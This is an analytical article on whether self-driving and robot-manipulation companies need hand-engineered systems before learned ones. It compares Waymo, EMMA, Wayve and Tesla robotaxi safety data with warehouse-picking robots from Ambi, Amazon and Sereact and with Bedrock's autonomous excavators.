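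In the cases behind the recall, the software had determined that the car should stop, but then gave more weight to something else. The problem was therefore not simply that a learned system had failed to learn a rule. Waymo doesn't say in its report which of the parts involved were trained and which were hand-written. A hand-engineered system could fail in the same way if a change to its prediction software affected its planner.

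A fixed rule against moving while the arm is out would have prevented that mistake, and Waymo's correction has a similar effect by stopping the car from putting the priority-vehicle feature first. It's less clear why the validation layer, which Waymo says checks paths against traffic laws, didn't reject those paths. Either it didn't enforce this law or it treated the law as no longer applying. But a fixed rule wouldn't have been enough on 12 January, because it only works if the car detects that the bus's signals are on. The car couldn't determine whether they were on, so it sent the question to a person, who answered incorrectly.

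The crash figures include none of this, because a car that passes a school bus and hits nobody adds only miles to its safety record. By contrast, when a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica that same January, causing minor injuries, the event counted as an injury crash. There is also no published figure for how often Waymos pass school buses per bus they meet, which a comparison with human drivers would need.

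### Why the record can't be credited to learning

Every comparison so far is between Waymo and human drivers. Finding out what learning contributed would require comparing Waymo with its earlier, engineered driver, and there is little evidence for that comparison. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd estimated that Google's self-driving cars had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers. The new IIHS figure is 68%. Google's cars drove far fewer miles and had test drivers who could take over, so the similar figures are weak evidence that replacing the engineered driver barely changed the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues conclude only that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding to new places.

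The yearly figures in the IIHS study look more promising, but they come from so few crashes that the fall in Waymo's crash rate could easily be chance. The rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 (16 crashes) to 1.18 in 2024 (47 crashes), while the human rate hardly moved. Waymo was also adding Los Angeles and Austin at the time, which changed the mix of streets.

Waymo's data page combines results from every software version since driverless service began. Over that period, the company has also introduced new sensors and updated its maps. Remote employees answer queries sent by the software, sometimes wrongly, and managers can keep the cars away from floods or construction zones that the software can't handle. A safer record could come from any of these rather than the learned driver. The learned driver might also allow Waymo to operate on harder streets, which would hide some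 of its safety benefit.

A cleaner test would put an old and a new version of the software in identical cars, assign the cars at random to the same streets, and keep the maps, operating limits and remote help the same. Serious crashes are too rare to give a quick answer, so the test would also have to count hard braking and near misses. Running both versions through the same simulated crashes would cost less. Waymo probably makes comparisons like these before each release, but the public figures only show how the whole service performs.

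## Skipping the engineered stage: EMMA, Wayve and Tesla

Waymo built its learned driver after a decade spent on an engineered one, so we can't tell from its history whether it needed the older system. Attempts that took a different route are better evidence. Researchers at Waymo made EMMA by turning a general-purpose AI model into a planner, without writing any driving rules for it. The British company Wayve has worked on learned driving since 2017. Tesla wrote an engineered system, scrapped it, and now carries passengers in cars that have no steering wheel.

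### EMMA: a path written as text

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, started with a small version of Gemini and trained it further on Waymo's driving recordings. Their model uses cameras but no lidar, radar or detailed map. It takes in images from all around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written out as text. It then writes the car's future positions, also as text:

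path = G(route command, past positions, camera images)

G is the retrained Gemini, which writes its answer one token at a time, as chatbots do.

In one of the paper's examples, the route command is to go straight. The prompt gives positions in metres ahead and metres to the side, with the car now at 0.00, 0.00, and lists nine earlier positions. The latest is −0.76, 0.00, so the car has covered 76 centimetres in the past fifth of a second. The prompt also includes recent speeds and accelerations, and a request for the path over the next five seconds. EMMA's answer begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" and has 25 points, ending at 31.83, 0.22. The gaps between points grow from 83 centimetres to 1.69 metres, so the car would speed up from about 9 mph to about 19 mph. Other software converts the points into steering and acceleration.

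MotionLM, Waymo's earlier forecasting model, had its own vocabulary of 169 movements. EMMA uses ordinary digits instead, which takes more tokens but lets it reuse as much as possible of what Gemini learned in pretraining. This format also lets the same model do other jobs when given a different prompt, such as listing the vehicles and pedestrians around the car or tracing the lanes it could drive in.

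The simplest version needs no human labels, because the recordings show where the car went next. Waymo's researchers had 203,117 hours of recordings to train on, and the model was still improving when they used all of them. A company could collect similar recordings by paying people to drive cars with cameras.

A more elaborate version writes a rationale as well as a path. It describes the scene, gives the positions of the important objects, says what they are doing, and states a decision such as "Keep speed, then brake." Writing the rationale improved planning by 6.7%. On its own, stating the decision improved planning by 3.0% and locating the important objects by 1.5%, while describing the scene made no difference. Preparing the training examples still involved some older methods. Existing perception and prediction models picked out the important objects, and a hand-written procedure sorted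 each recorded path into one of 12 decisions.

The rationale may not reliably show why the model chose a path. Hwang and colleagues found that the model planned about equally well when it wrote the path first and the rationale afterwards. This suggests that the model benefited mostly from learning to produce rationales rather than from consulting them. They say that the rationale and the path usually agree, but that this isn't guaranteed.

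### What EMMA could and couldn't do

The table shows how far each model's planned position was from the car's recorded position in one set of tests. The researchers adapted MotionLM and another Waymo predictor, Wayformer, into planners.

| Model | Error after 1 second | Error after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.045 m | 0.696 m |
| Wayformer | 0.046 m | 0.628 m |
| EMMA | 0.032 m | 0.681 m |
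| EMMA, with Waymo's larger dataset | 0.030 m | 0.610 m |
| EMMA, with the larger dataset and rationales | 0.027 m | 0.543 m |

EMMA did well given that it had to interpret the images itself, while MotionLM received tidy descriptions of objects and roads, which relied heavily on lidar and human labelling. But when the models trained on the same public data, Wayformer was still better at five seconds. EMMA overtook it only after training on far more driving data, so the best result in the table doesn't show that EMMA's design was better.

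Hwang and colleagues also measured how much Gemini's general knowledge contributed. On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short scenes, EMMA's average error was 0.32 metres when training started from Gemini and 0.37 metres when it started from random numbers. Adding Waymo's larger dataset reduced the error to 0.29 metres, a record at the time. The gain from Gemini is modest, but nuScenes may not be the best test of it because, as the researchers acknowledge, a planner can handle many of the scenes just by extending the car's past motion.

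These were all open-loop tests, which can be a poor guide to how well a model drives. A closed-loop test would have required simulating camera images at every step, which the researchers identified as a major burden.

The EMMA paper lists other limits too. The model considered at most four frames of video, too few to show that a van hasn't moved for a minute. A faster variant, without the written reasoning, produced three plans a second, so a car travelling at 34 mph would cover about five metres between plans. In one published failure, the model planned a path too close to a motorbike. In another, it missed a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to edge left, as a car does to get past a double-parked van.

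Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that retraining a vision-language model like this is the easiest way to get started, and that the result drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what full autonomy needs. To use made-up numbers, if the model made a dangerous mistake every thousand miles and a driverless service could tolerate one every million, the mistakes would have to become a thousand times rarer, or three orders of magnitude. A person watching the road could catch most of them, so Dolgov thinks such a model may be all that a driver-assistance product needs.

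EMMA's results come from a small 2024 model, and Waymo has continued to develop the idea. According to Understanding AI, the vision-language model in Waymo's current cars is very similar to EMMA but now works alongside a faster network that fuses data from all the sensors. Without that network, according to the same article, the system would closely resemble what Tesla and Wayve use.

### Wayve: learning from the beginning

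Wayve is the clearest test because it set out to avoid the engineered stage. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls that the company's first pitch to investors in 2017 described classical robotics, in which people split driving into components and "largely hand-engineer them". Wayve took the opposite approach and now trains one large network to do all of the driving. It argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.

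Wayve (2026) describes a "fleet learning loop" for training, evaluating and deploying its models, and GAIA, a system that generates realistic driving videos. Neither the loop nor GAIA requires an engineered driver.

Wayve may not rely on this network alone, however. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but couldn't find out what it does. In 2024, Wayve had described an "Emergency Reflex" that it trains using simulation and could supply with data from additional sensors. This sounds a little like Waymo's fast sensor-fusion network. If the two have a similar purpose, Wayve has avoided hand-written driving rules without relying on a single network.

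Wayve's best evidence that its driver generalises is a tour of 90 cities in 90 days. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) cites the tour as a sign that learned drivers can expand quickly. But brief visits, like Google's ten routes in 2010, are weak evidence of how well the car would drive in those cities every day with nobody to help.

On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering rides to the public in London. The cars, electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, can go anywhere in the city except its airports. A licensed driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the city's transport authority approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial.

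A trial of this size can't produce much safety data. If all 15 cars drove 100 miles a day for a year, they would cover about 550,000 miles. At the human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found in Waymo's American cities, people would have about two reportable crashes over that distance. London's rate may differ, but the count would still be tiny, and the drivers would prevent some of the crashes the software would have had on its own.

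Waymo began regular driverless trips about eight years after Google started the project. Wayve's London cars still have drivers nine years after the company started, so starting with learning hasn't obviously saved it any time. The comparison is rough, because Waymo began its driverless trips in one quiet suburb and Wayve is serving nearly all of London. The authorities also approved Wayve's trial as a supervised one, so the drivers' presence doesn't show how close the software is to driving without them. The methods available in 2017 were much weaker than today's, so a company starting now might move faster than Wayve did.

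### Tesla: from written code to customers' driving

Tesla did build an engineered stack. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, says the company used an explicit, modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but then found that "codifying human values was really difficult". For a car waiting behind a double-parked van, for example, an engineer has to choose a number for how much risk from oncoming traffic to accept to avoid a given delay. A network can learn an answer from thousands of drivers who have faced the same choice. Tesla replaced the old code with an end-to-end network around 2023.

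Tesla's network uses only cameras. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* explains that Tesla trains it on recordings from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible for the driving. Waymo had to pay its own drivers to make such recordings.

It is harder to say whether those recordings depended on the engineered stack. Tesla needed only cameras in its cars to record customers driving by hand. To record customers correcting the software, it needed software good enough for people to use, and for years that software was partly hand-written. The old system also gave Tesla's engineers practice in testing and releasing driving software, and gave the company a reason to fit cameras to its cars. Tesla's example therefore shows that a company can discard an engineered planner, as Waymo did, but not that it can manage without ever having had one.

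Tesla, like Wayve, presents its network as simple and monolithic. Understanding AI suspects that both companies play down the separate parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a radical break with the past. Tesla certainly has a human backup in its remote operators, who can take over the driving. The remote staff in Waymo's Phoenix service answered questions but didn't steer.

### From twenty cars to more than a thousand

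Tesla began giving robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and a safety monitor in each. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wanted 500 cars by the end of that year. Public rides without a monitor started in January 2026, but the fleet stayed small. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026), published in a Chinese business newspaper in June 2026, put the number of unsupervised cars at about 20, all in Austin. Texas had registered 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos. Musk had said Tesla was waiting for version 15 of its driving software before expanding further.

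Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July. By 3 September the total had passed one million, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). On the same day, Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin.

By late November, Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, including 285 in a single day. Riders had logged only 518 of them on the road, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). On 2 December, a tracking website that relies partly on public reports counted more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet. The Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start service in Miami on 10 December.

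That same day, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it wasn't clear whether this included supervised rides or testing. If every mile was unsupervised, the fleet drove about nine million of them in the 90 days after 3 September. That is 77 miles a day for each of 1,300 cars, and more in practice because many of the cars joined late in that period. Waymo's cars average roughly 140 miles a day, so the total is possible. But Tesla called the miles in its earlier figures "unsupervised" and these "autonomous", which may mean that the new total includes supervised miles.

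### Tesla's safety record

In July, Tesla's AI chief said the fleet had driven its 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have had one or two reportable crashes over that distance, so a clean record could easily be luck. The claim also depends on what Tesla counts as notable.

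Federal crash reports show that Tesla's Austin cars had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Two caused minor injuries. The reports that followed the Cybercab's first two months of service list eight crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the cars were driverless, and the other four had a person at the controls in Austin, Utah, Philadelphia and Tampa.

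Most of these were minor. One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another car ran into the back of a Cybercab in traffic. Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds mentions a 5 mph crash in Austin that sent someone to hospital, while Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, says both injury crashes happened on faster runs with test drivers. It agrees that none of the driverless cars was going faster than about 5 mph.

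Loynds also reports that every remote takeover in the crash records ended in a collision. Those records include only crashes, so they show that remote driving sometimes goes wrong, but not how often.

Tesla's robotaxis of all kinds have had more than 40 reported incidents. Dividing 40 by 10 million miles gives a rate of four per million, but its closeness to the human rate of 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues calculated means very little. The Tesla count includes contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, which they would probably have left out because nobody would call the police about it. The miles may also cover different driving from the incidents. Tesla would have to publish its unsupervised mileage by city, with matching crash reports, to allow the comparison that the IIHS made for Waymo.

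The much larger record from customers' cars doesn't fill the gap, because it measures the software and a supervising person together. Tesla says its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 crashes that set off an airbag in the first nine months of 2026 and argues that crashes are growing faster than mileage. City streets now account for 42% of FSD's miles, up from 36% a year earlier, which could explain part of the increase. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further deadly crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on, but outsiders can learn only a limited amount from the federal records because they are redacted.

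Regulators are looking into two other matters. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an examination of how Tesla certified that a car without ordinary controls meets federal safety standards, including how far it relied on deciding that some standards don't apply. That concerns the vehicle more than its driving. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The agency hadn't yet decided whether to investigate and knew of no related crashes. If the allegation is right, one possible cause is the training data, because many people speed in school zones and a network that copies people can copy that too.

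### What "no shortcut" means

In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that AI offers no shortcut to safe self-driving. His comments and the post Waymo published with them contain several separate arguments for this view.

Even the best AI models hallucinate, Thirumalai said, and a car can't discard a bad answer and try again. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo hasn't published the test results behind this finding, though Dolgov's description of EMMA-style models is consistent with it. Waymo recommends an independent layer that checks the model's output and can reject a dangerous path, which a company can add even if it has never written an engineered driver.

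Waymo and Tesla also differ on sensors. Waymo found while training its models that cameras, lidar and radar together gave much better visibility than any smaller combination. Electrek rightly reads this as a criticism of Tesla, which uses only cameras. But the choice of sensors is separate from the choice between hand-written rules and a learned driver.

So Waymo's arguments don't show that a company must begin with hand-written driving rules. In its own post, Waymo calls the industry's early collections of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and says it prefers to let data decide what matters instead of "brittle human priors". Cheeky Pint's John Collison asked Dolgov whether, knowing what he knows now, he could have had a successful Waymo on the market in 2015. Dolgov said no, because the breakthroughs in AI and computing since then had been critical. Newer companies can use those breakthroughs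 from the start. They still have to learn how to evaluate a driver and run empty cars, but nothing Dolgov said suggests that they must first write a planner by hand.

### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

Waymo's remaining argument against Tesla's route is that simply improving a driver-assistance system leads to a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of the mountain until you reach it. Waymo thinks only a purpose-built system, hardened by driving with nobody in the car, can become safe enough, because supervising drivers hide some of the software's mistakes.

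When Electrek covered the argument in August, it noted that Musk had claimed many times to have solved autonomy, and that by some counts Tesla's robotaxi fleet was shrinking. Three months later the fleet had grown to more than a thousand cars. Tesla's approach has now led to a commercial service in cars that passengers can't steer. If Waymo meant that improving driver assistance can never lead to driverless cars, Tesla has shown that this claim was wrong.

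But Waymo claims only that full autonomy can't be *safely* achieved this way, and there isn't enough crash data available to tell whether that's true. Tesla also did more than improve its assistance software. It ran robotaxis with monitors for months, then a handful without them, and designed a car for the purpose. Its driverless miles now give it some of the experience Waymo calls irreplaceable, so Waymo may be right that this experience is necessary but wrong about which companies can get it.

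### The case for scale and simplicity

Against Waymo's approach, Tesla and Wayve cite what AI researchers call the Bitter Lesson, the observation that simple methods trained with more data and computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. By this argument, Waymo's extra sensors, maps and separate modules help today but will become a burden as the models improve. Zhou Guang, who runs the Chinese driving-software company DeepRoute, likewise told 刘 that self-driving can't depend on prior information and rules in the long run, and that the model's ability matters most.

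Tesla's fast expansion partly supports them. Waymo took about ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, as Kothari observes, while Tesla took about 18 months from its first robotaxi rides. But counting from those rides, in June 2025, leaves out the years Tesla had already spent on driver assistance. Tesla also expanded mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in most states. And a company can expand its fleet quickly whether or not its software is ready, so fleet growth is evidence about safety only when combined with a crash rate.

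The two approaches are also more similar than they sound. Waymo trains its networks end to end and has moved towards fewer, larger models. Anguelov told an interviewer in 2025 that there was "no consensus yet" on whether a driver should have one component or several, and that Waymo would use whatever worked best. Understanding AI points out that Waymo could remove the sensor-fusion network if it stopped being useful, and expects Wayve to need more components that engineers can test separately as it prepares a commercial service.

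All three companies have a financial reason to exaggerate their differences. Waymo has a head start to protect. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024 while promising "foundation models for autonomy", and hopes about self-driving have lifted Tesla's share price. Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes targets of one million robotaxis in operation and 10 million active FSD subscriptions. FSD subscribers still have to supervise their cars, so Tesla can profit from improving driver assistance even if Waymo is right that it won't lead to full autonomy.

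## Warehouse picking: engineering first, then learning from the parcels

Waymo, Wayve and Tesla could all learn from recordings of people driving, but people sort parcels by hand rather than by operating a robot. To collect training data for a robot arm, a company can pay people to steer it remotely (teleoperation), or it can build an arm that works well enough to sell, then record it at work. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends selling first and gives Waymo as an example. He also co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots, so he has a financial interest in the argument.

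### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, measures the shortage of robot data in units of time, a method he takes from Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. He explained the calculation in a podcast interview, A3's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025). A person would need about 1.2 billion hours to read everything used to train a large vision-language model. Physical Intelligence had recorded 10,000 hours of teleoperation, roughly one year of a robot working day and night.

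1.2 billion hours ÷ 10,000 hours per year = 120,000 years

Goldberg rounds this down to 100,000 years, but he told A3 that he doesn't believe it will take that long. The calculation assumes that companies keep collecting one year of data per year and an hour of robot work teaches as much as an hour of reading.

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* changes both assumptions. It counts only ten useful pieces of data per second, because it assumes robot recordings are very repetitive. At that rate, one robot would need about 70,000 years to match the training data of Llama 2, an older language model, and a thousand robots would need 70 years. If every robot-year also came with ten years' worth of simulation and ten of human video, and each source cut the time tenfold, the total would fall to 0.7 years. These multipliers affect the answer far more than the original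 calculation does, and the post describes them as guesses.

Goldberg doubts that simulation and video can help much. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. He points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that teleoperation is slow, because eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data.

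The remaining option is robots doing paid work. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry and physics, until a robot does one job well enough for customers to buy it. The data it collects on the job would then be used to improve it and help it learn similar jobs. He accepts that learned models will eventually beat the engineered methods. He and the people who want to rely on data alone disagree about what to do until then.

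Roboticists also disagree about whether to rely on physics-based models. At a 2025 conference debate that Goldberg moderated, Daniela Rus of MIT argued that such models can't capture tasks such as folding laundry at all, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Her colleague Leslie Kaelbling replied that without them, "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't."

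Waymo is a weaker example of Goldberg's plan than he suggests. He writes that he has "been told" that Waymo succeeded by combining learning and engineering, which is broadly right. But Waymo's learned driver seems to have got most of its examples of good driving from people. Parcel sorting is a better test of his plan because the robot has to produce the examples through its own work.

### Learning to grasp from physics

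Ambi's technology grew out of Dex-Net, a research project at Berkeley that Jeff Mahler worked on for his doctorate. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, wanted to train a network to choose grasps without spending months collecting real ones. They did it like this:

1. They took 1,500 3D models of objects and generated up to 100 ways for a two-fingered gripper to hold each one.

2. For each grasp, a physics formula estimated how well the grip would resist pushes and twists, averaged over random errors in the object's position, the gripper's position and the friction. A grasp counted as good if this score passed a threshold and the gripper didn't hit anything. About 21% passed.

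3. Software drew each object as a depth camera would see it lying on a table. This produced 6.7 million examples, each pairing an image and a grasp with a verdict.

4. A neural network learned to predict the verdict from the image and the grasp.

On the real robot, software proposed several hundred grasps, the network estimated each one's chance of success, and the arm tried the highest-rated grasp it could reach. The table shows the share of attempts in which the gripper lifted the object and kept hold of it when shaken.

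| How the robot chose its grasp | 8 known objects | 10 new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule (grip opposite edges near the centre) | 70% | 60% |
| Matching the object to a stored 3D model | 95% | 52% |
| Network trained on 400 real grasps | 80% | 68% |
| Network trained on simulated grasps | 93% | 80% |

Matching worked best on objects the robot had on file and worst on new ones, which is a serious problem in a warehouse that handles anything people order. Each figure for new objects comes from only 50 attempts, so the lead over the network trained on real grasps could be chance, but the lead over matching is too large to be chance.

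A later version, Dex-Net 4.0, added a suction cup and trained on more than five million grasps in simulated heaps. *Learning Ambidextrous Robot Grasping Policies* reports that it succeeded in 95% of attempts and made 300 successful picks an hour, which works out to about 16 failures an hour.

Ambi used a network to choose grasps from the start, rather than hand-written rules. People wrote the physics that produced the training data. This is also in tension with Goldberg's warning about simulation, probably because picking up a parcel mostly requires finding a good place to hold it, while pouring water or threading a needle requires getting the contact right from moment to moment.

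### Ambi's sorters and PRIME-1

Ambi started in 2018. Goldberg told A3 that a success rate above 90% was enough to make the machines worth buying. By early 2025 the company had deployed more than 80 AmbiSort machines, and he says they had sorted over 100 million parcels in four years. Ambi recorded every pick, at first partly to help with maintenance, and later realised that it could train new models on the records.

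*PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, puts the collection at more than 200,000 operating hours and well over a billion images. Those hours are the "22 years" of data in Goldberg's article, and they imply about 500 parcels an hour per machine. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, which is roughly one in a hundred or fewer.

PRIME-1 is a foundation model for warehouse robots, which Ambi announced in January 2025. In its first stage of training, it learned to reconstruct what one camera recorded from the image of another camera looking at the same scene. This needs no human labels, and a network can't do it well without learning something about depth and shape. Ambi used 20 million images for this stage, then trained the model further on two specific jobs:

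- In judging depth from a pair of images, PRIME-1 made 19% less error than Ambi's previous best model, with a laser scanner providing the correct answers.
- In predicting whether a grasp would succeed, it made 16% less error than the model Ambi had been using.

The 16% grasping result is a reduction in the model's average prediction error, not in the number of dropped parcels. If the old model's predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average, the new one's would be off by 8.4. Goldberg says that picking has become more accurate too, but gives no number. PRIME-1 also has a newer design than the models it replaced, so the records may not explain all of the improvement. Better evidence that the records helped is that the depth error kept falling as Satish and colleagues trained on more of them.

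All these figures come from Ambi or its co-founder, and they are hard to reconcile. Satish and colleagues say PRIME-1's training data is equivalent to 20,000 hours of operation and was about 10% of the data they had. In a press release, Ambi Robotics says the same 20 million images span 150,000 hours and make up about 1% of its data. Perhaps Ambi sampled a few images from each of many hours, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

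By 2026, Ambi Robotics was claiming more than 250,000 hours, 150 million parcels and "over 99.9% uptime". Uptime measures how often a machine is available, not how often it picks correctly.

### Amazon replaces its rules

Amazon has published a more direct test of the staged path. Its Robin arms pick packages from a jumbled pile on a conveyor belt and put them on small mobile robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system previously ranked possible picks using hand-made rules, which favoured large packages, packages on top of the pile, spots near a package's centre and picks that used more suction cups. The rules worked in ordinary scenes but failed in complicated ones, and adding a rule for every case "quickly becomes intractable", the same problem Waymo's engineers faced with buses.

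The researchers replaced the ranking with a model trained on about 395,000 picks from Amazon's warehouses. The model is a set of decision trees, much simpler than a neural network. It uses measurements such as the package's height and how flat its surface is to estimate the chance that a pick will succeed. Conventional software still checks that the arm can reach the package without hitting anything.

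The new ranking did better in production than the hand-made rules, and retraining it on more recent picks improved it again. Robin handled over 200 million packages during the evaluation. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports a later total of over two billion. Amazon's own staff ran the study, but they compared a learned system with the engineered one it replaced, on the same job. Waymo has not published such a comparison.

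The old rules also aimed for the centre of each package, so the records contained few picks anywhere else. For one version of the training set, the researchers swapped in about 41,000 picks at more random points. ChauffeurNet's recordings of careful drivers had a similar gap.

Amazon didn't need a huge fleet to get this much data, either. At five million packages a day, Robin makes 395,000 picks in about two hours. Ten test arms working at Ambi's pace could make that many in about 80 hours. They would need longer to collect the nearly 60,000 failures in the training set, though, and the trial wouldn't cover the same variety of packages and equipment. The engineered system supplied useful data, but a company could probably have collected enough for a first learned model with a much smaller trial.

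### Why a warehouse is a forgiving place to learn

Goldberg told A3 that dropping something in a warehouse is "no big deal". Staff pick up the fallen boxes at the end of the day, and a failure rate of several per cent is acceptable, which it would not be for car crashes.

The robots can also log their own results, so nobody has to watch a recording to judge whether a pick worked. Amazon's data includes the outcome of each pick, and Robin scans every package it lifts.

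Picking robots fail often enough that new models can be tested quickly. Suppose Ambi wants to test whether a new model cuts drops from 1% to 0.8%. It needs about 35,000 picks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. Eighty machines handling 500 parcels an hour each would make those 70,000 picks in under two hours. Waymo can't test for fatal crashes this way because they are far too rare.

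These advantages shrink as robots follow the path Goldberg proposes, from moving things to making things, and then to maintaining things and caring for people. A dropped silicon wafer can cost tens of thousands of dollars, he says, and a home robot might spill hot soup on the person it is looking after. Robots would therefore have to become more reliable as their mistakes became more serious.

### Do parcels teach anything except parcels?

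The main objection to Goldberg's plan is that a robot doing one job all day learns mostly about that job. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* argues that the world's millions of working robots produce "very little useful data" for a general model, because most repeat one task in one place. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) puts that fleet's pace at about 800,000 a week, but unloading more boxes doesn't solve the problem, because a robot could do so without learning another task, such as opening them.

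Goldberg agrees that general-purpose robots need varied data, and says companies can get it by taking on one related job at a time. His example is AmbiStack, a machine that stacks parcels on pallets. He says it leaves 30% less empty space than a competitor's system. In August 2026, Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* described a deployment in which AmbiStack works alongside robots that unload trailers.

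The sorting records helped Ambi build 3D models of parcels, but AmbiStack learned how to stack them through reinforcement learning in simulation. AmbiStack is also still a parcel-handling machine, and Ambi envisions parcel-handling uses for the four skills it now licenses to other robot makers. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists these skills as identifying, inspecting, picking and placing items.

One of Ambi's own results supports the objection. When Satish and colleagues did the first stage of training on public images instead of warehouse ones, the depth error was 23% higher. They present this as a reason to value warehouse data, but it could also mean that warehouse data is a poor substitute for data from other settings. The comparison isn't conclusive either way, because they don't say whether the two sets of images were the same size.

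The German company Sereact has tried a wider range of jobs. Amer, Bankovic and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex 2.0*, describe a model that imagines several possible futures before the robot moves, and gives each a score:

score = progress − λ · (risk of failure) + β · (chance of finishing the task)

Here λ and β set how much risk and completion count towards the score. Sereact trained the part that calculates the score on its records of robots at work, which include slips, jams and collisions that are hard to stage in a laboratory. Cortex 2.0 beat the other models in all four of the company's tests, including sorting screws and unpacking shoeboxes, and needed no human help. In October 2026, Sereact's two-armed robots began sorting returned clothes for the retailer Zalando, as Popa (2026) reported in *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*.

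This is the best sign so far that warehouse records can help with more than picking up parcels. But Cortex 2.0 also learned from internet video, public robot datasets, teleoperation and synthetic data, so its success can't be credited to those records alone.

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) tests a smaller claim more cleanly. The researchers put a robot to work in a library identifying Chinese books, then used the data it collected to retrain its vision-language model. The model got better at identifying the books and also at a related skill, reading text in several languages. Goldberg's gap, however, is mainly about using hands.

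A fleet can also avoid the problem by doing varied work from the beginning. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), one model learned from the combined experience of 16 two-armed robots, including the moments when people stepped in. The robots performed eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, and the longest tasks improved most. But the robots started with a general-purpose model already trained on other robots' data, so nobody had to build a single-purpose machine first.

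## Excavators: Bedrock Robotics carries the method to construction

Excavators, like cars and unlike warehouse arms, already have a person at the controls, so a company can record skilled work by fitting sensors to an ordinary machine. Bedrock Robotics, based in San Francisco, trained a system on such recordings, and its excavators now dig with nobody on board.

Boris Sofman, who led Waymo's self-driving trucks, founded Bedrock in May 2024 with Kevin Peterson, who had led perception work at Waymo, and several others. Sofman told Oitzman for *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone* (2025) that none of Bedrock's engineers wrote software for the excavator "to explain how to operate this machine". Bedrock therefore skipped hand-written rules, the first stage of the staged path, although its founders had seen the results of that stage at Waymo.

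### The trucks came first

Waymo had already tried to move its driver from cars to trucks. Peterson, who also worked on the trucks, recalls in LeadDev's *Hard-won lessons on building and scaling ML models* (2025) that a model designed for cars needed only about 10% more data, collected from trucks, to work well on trucks. Sofman's figure of 85% car data for one truck model implies about 18% more, so the two recollections are roughly consistent. Neither man has said how well the trucks drove.

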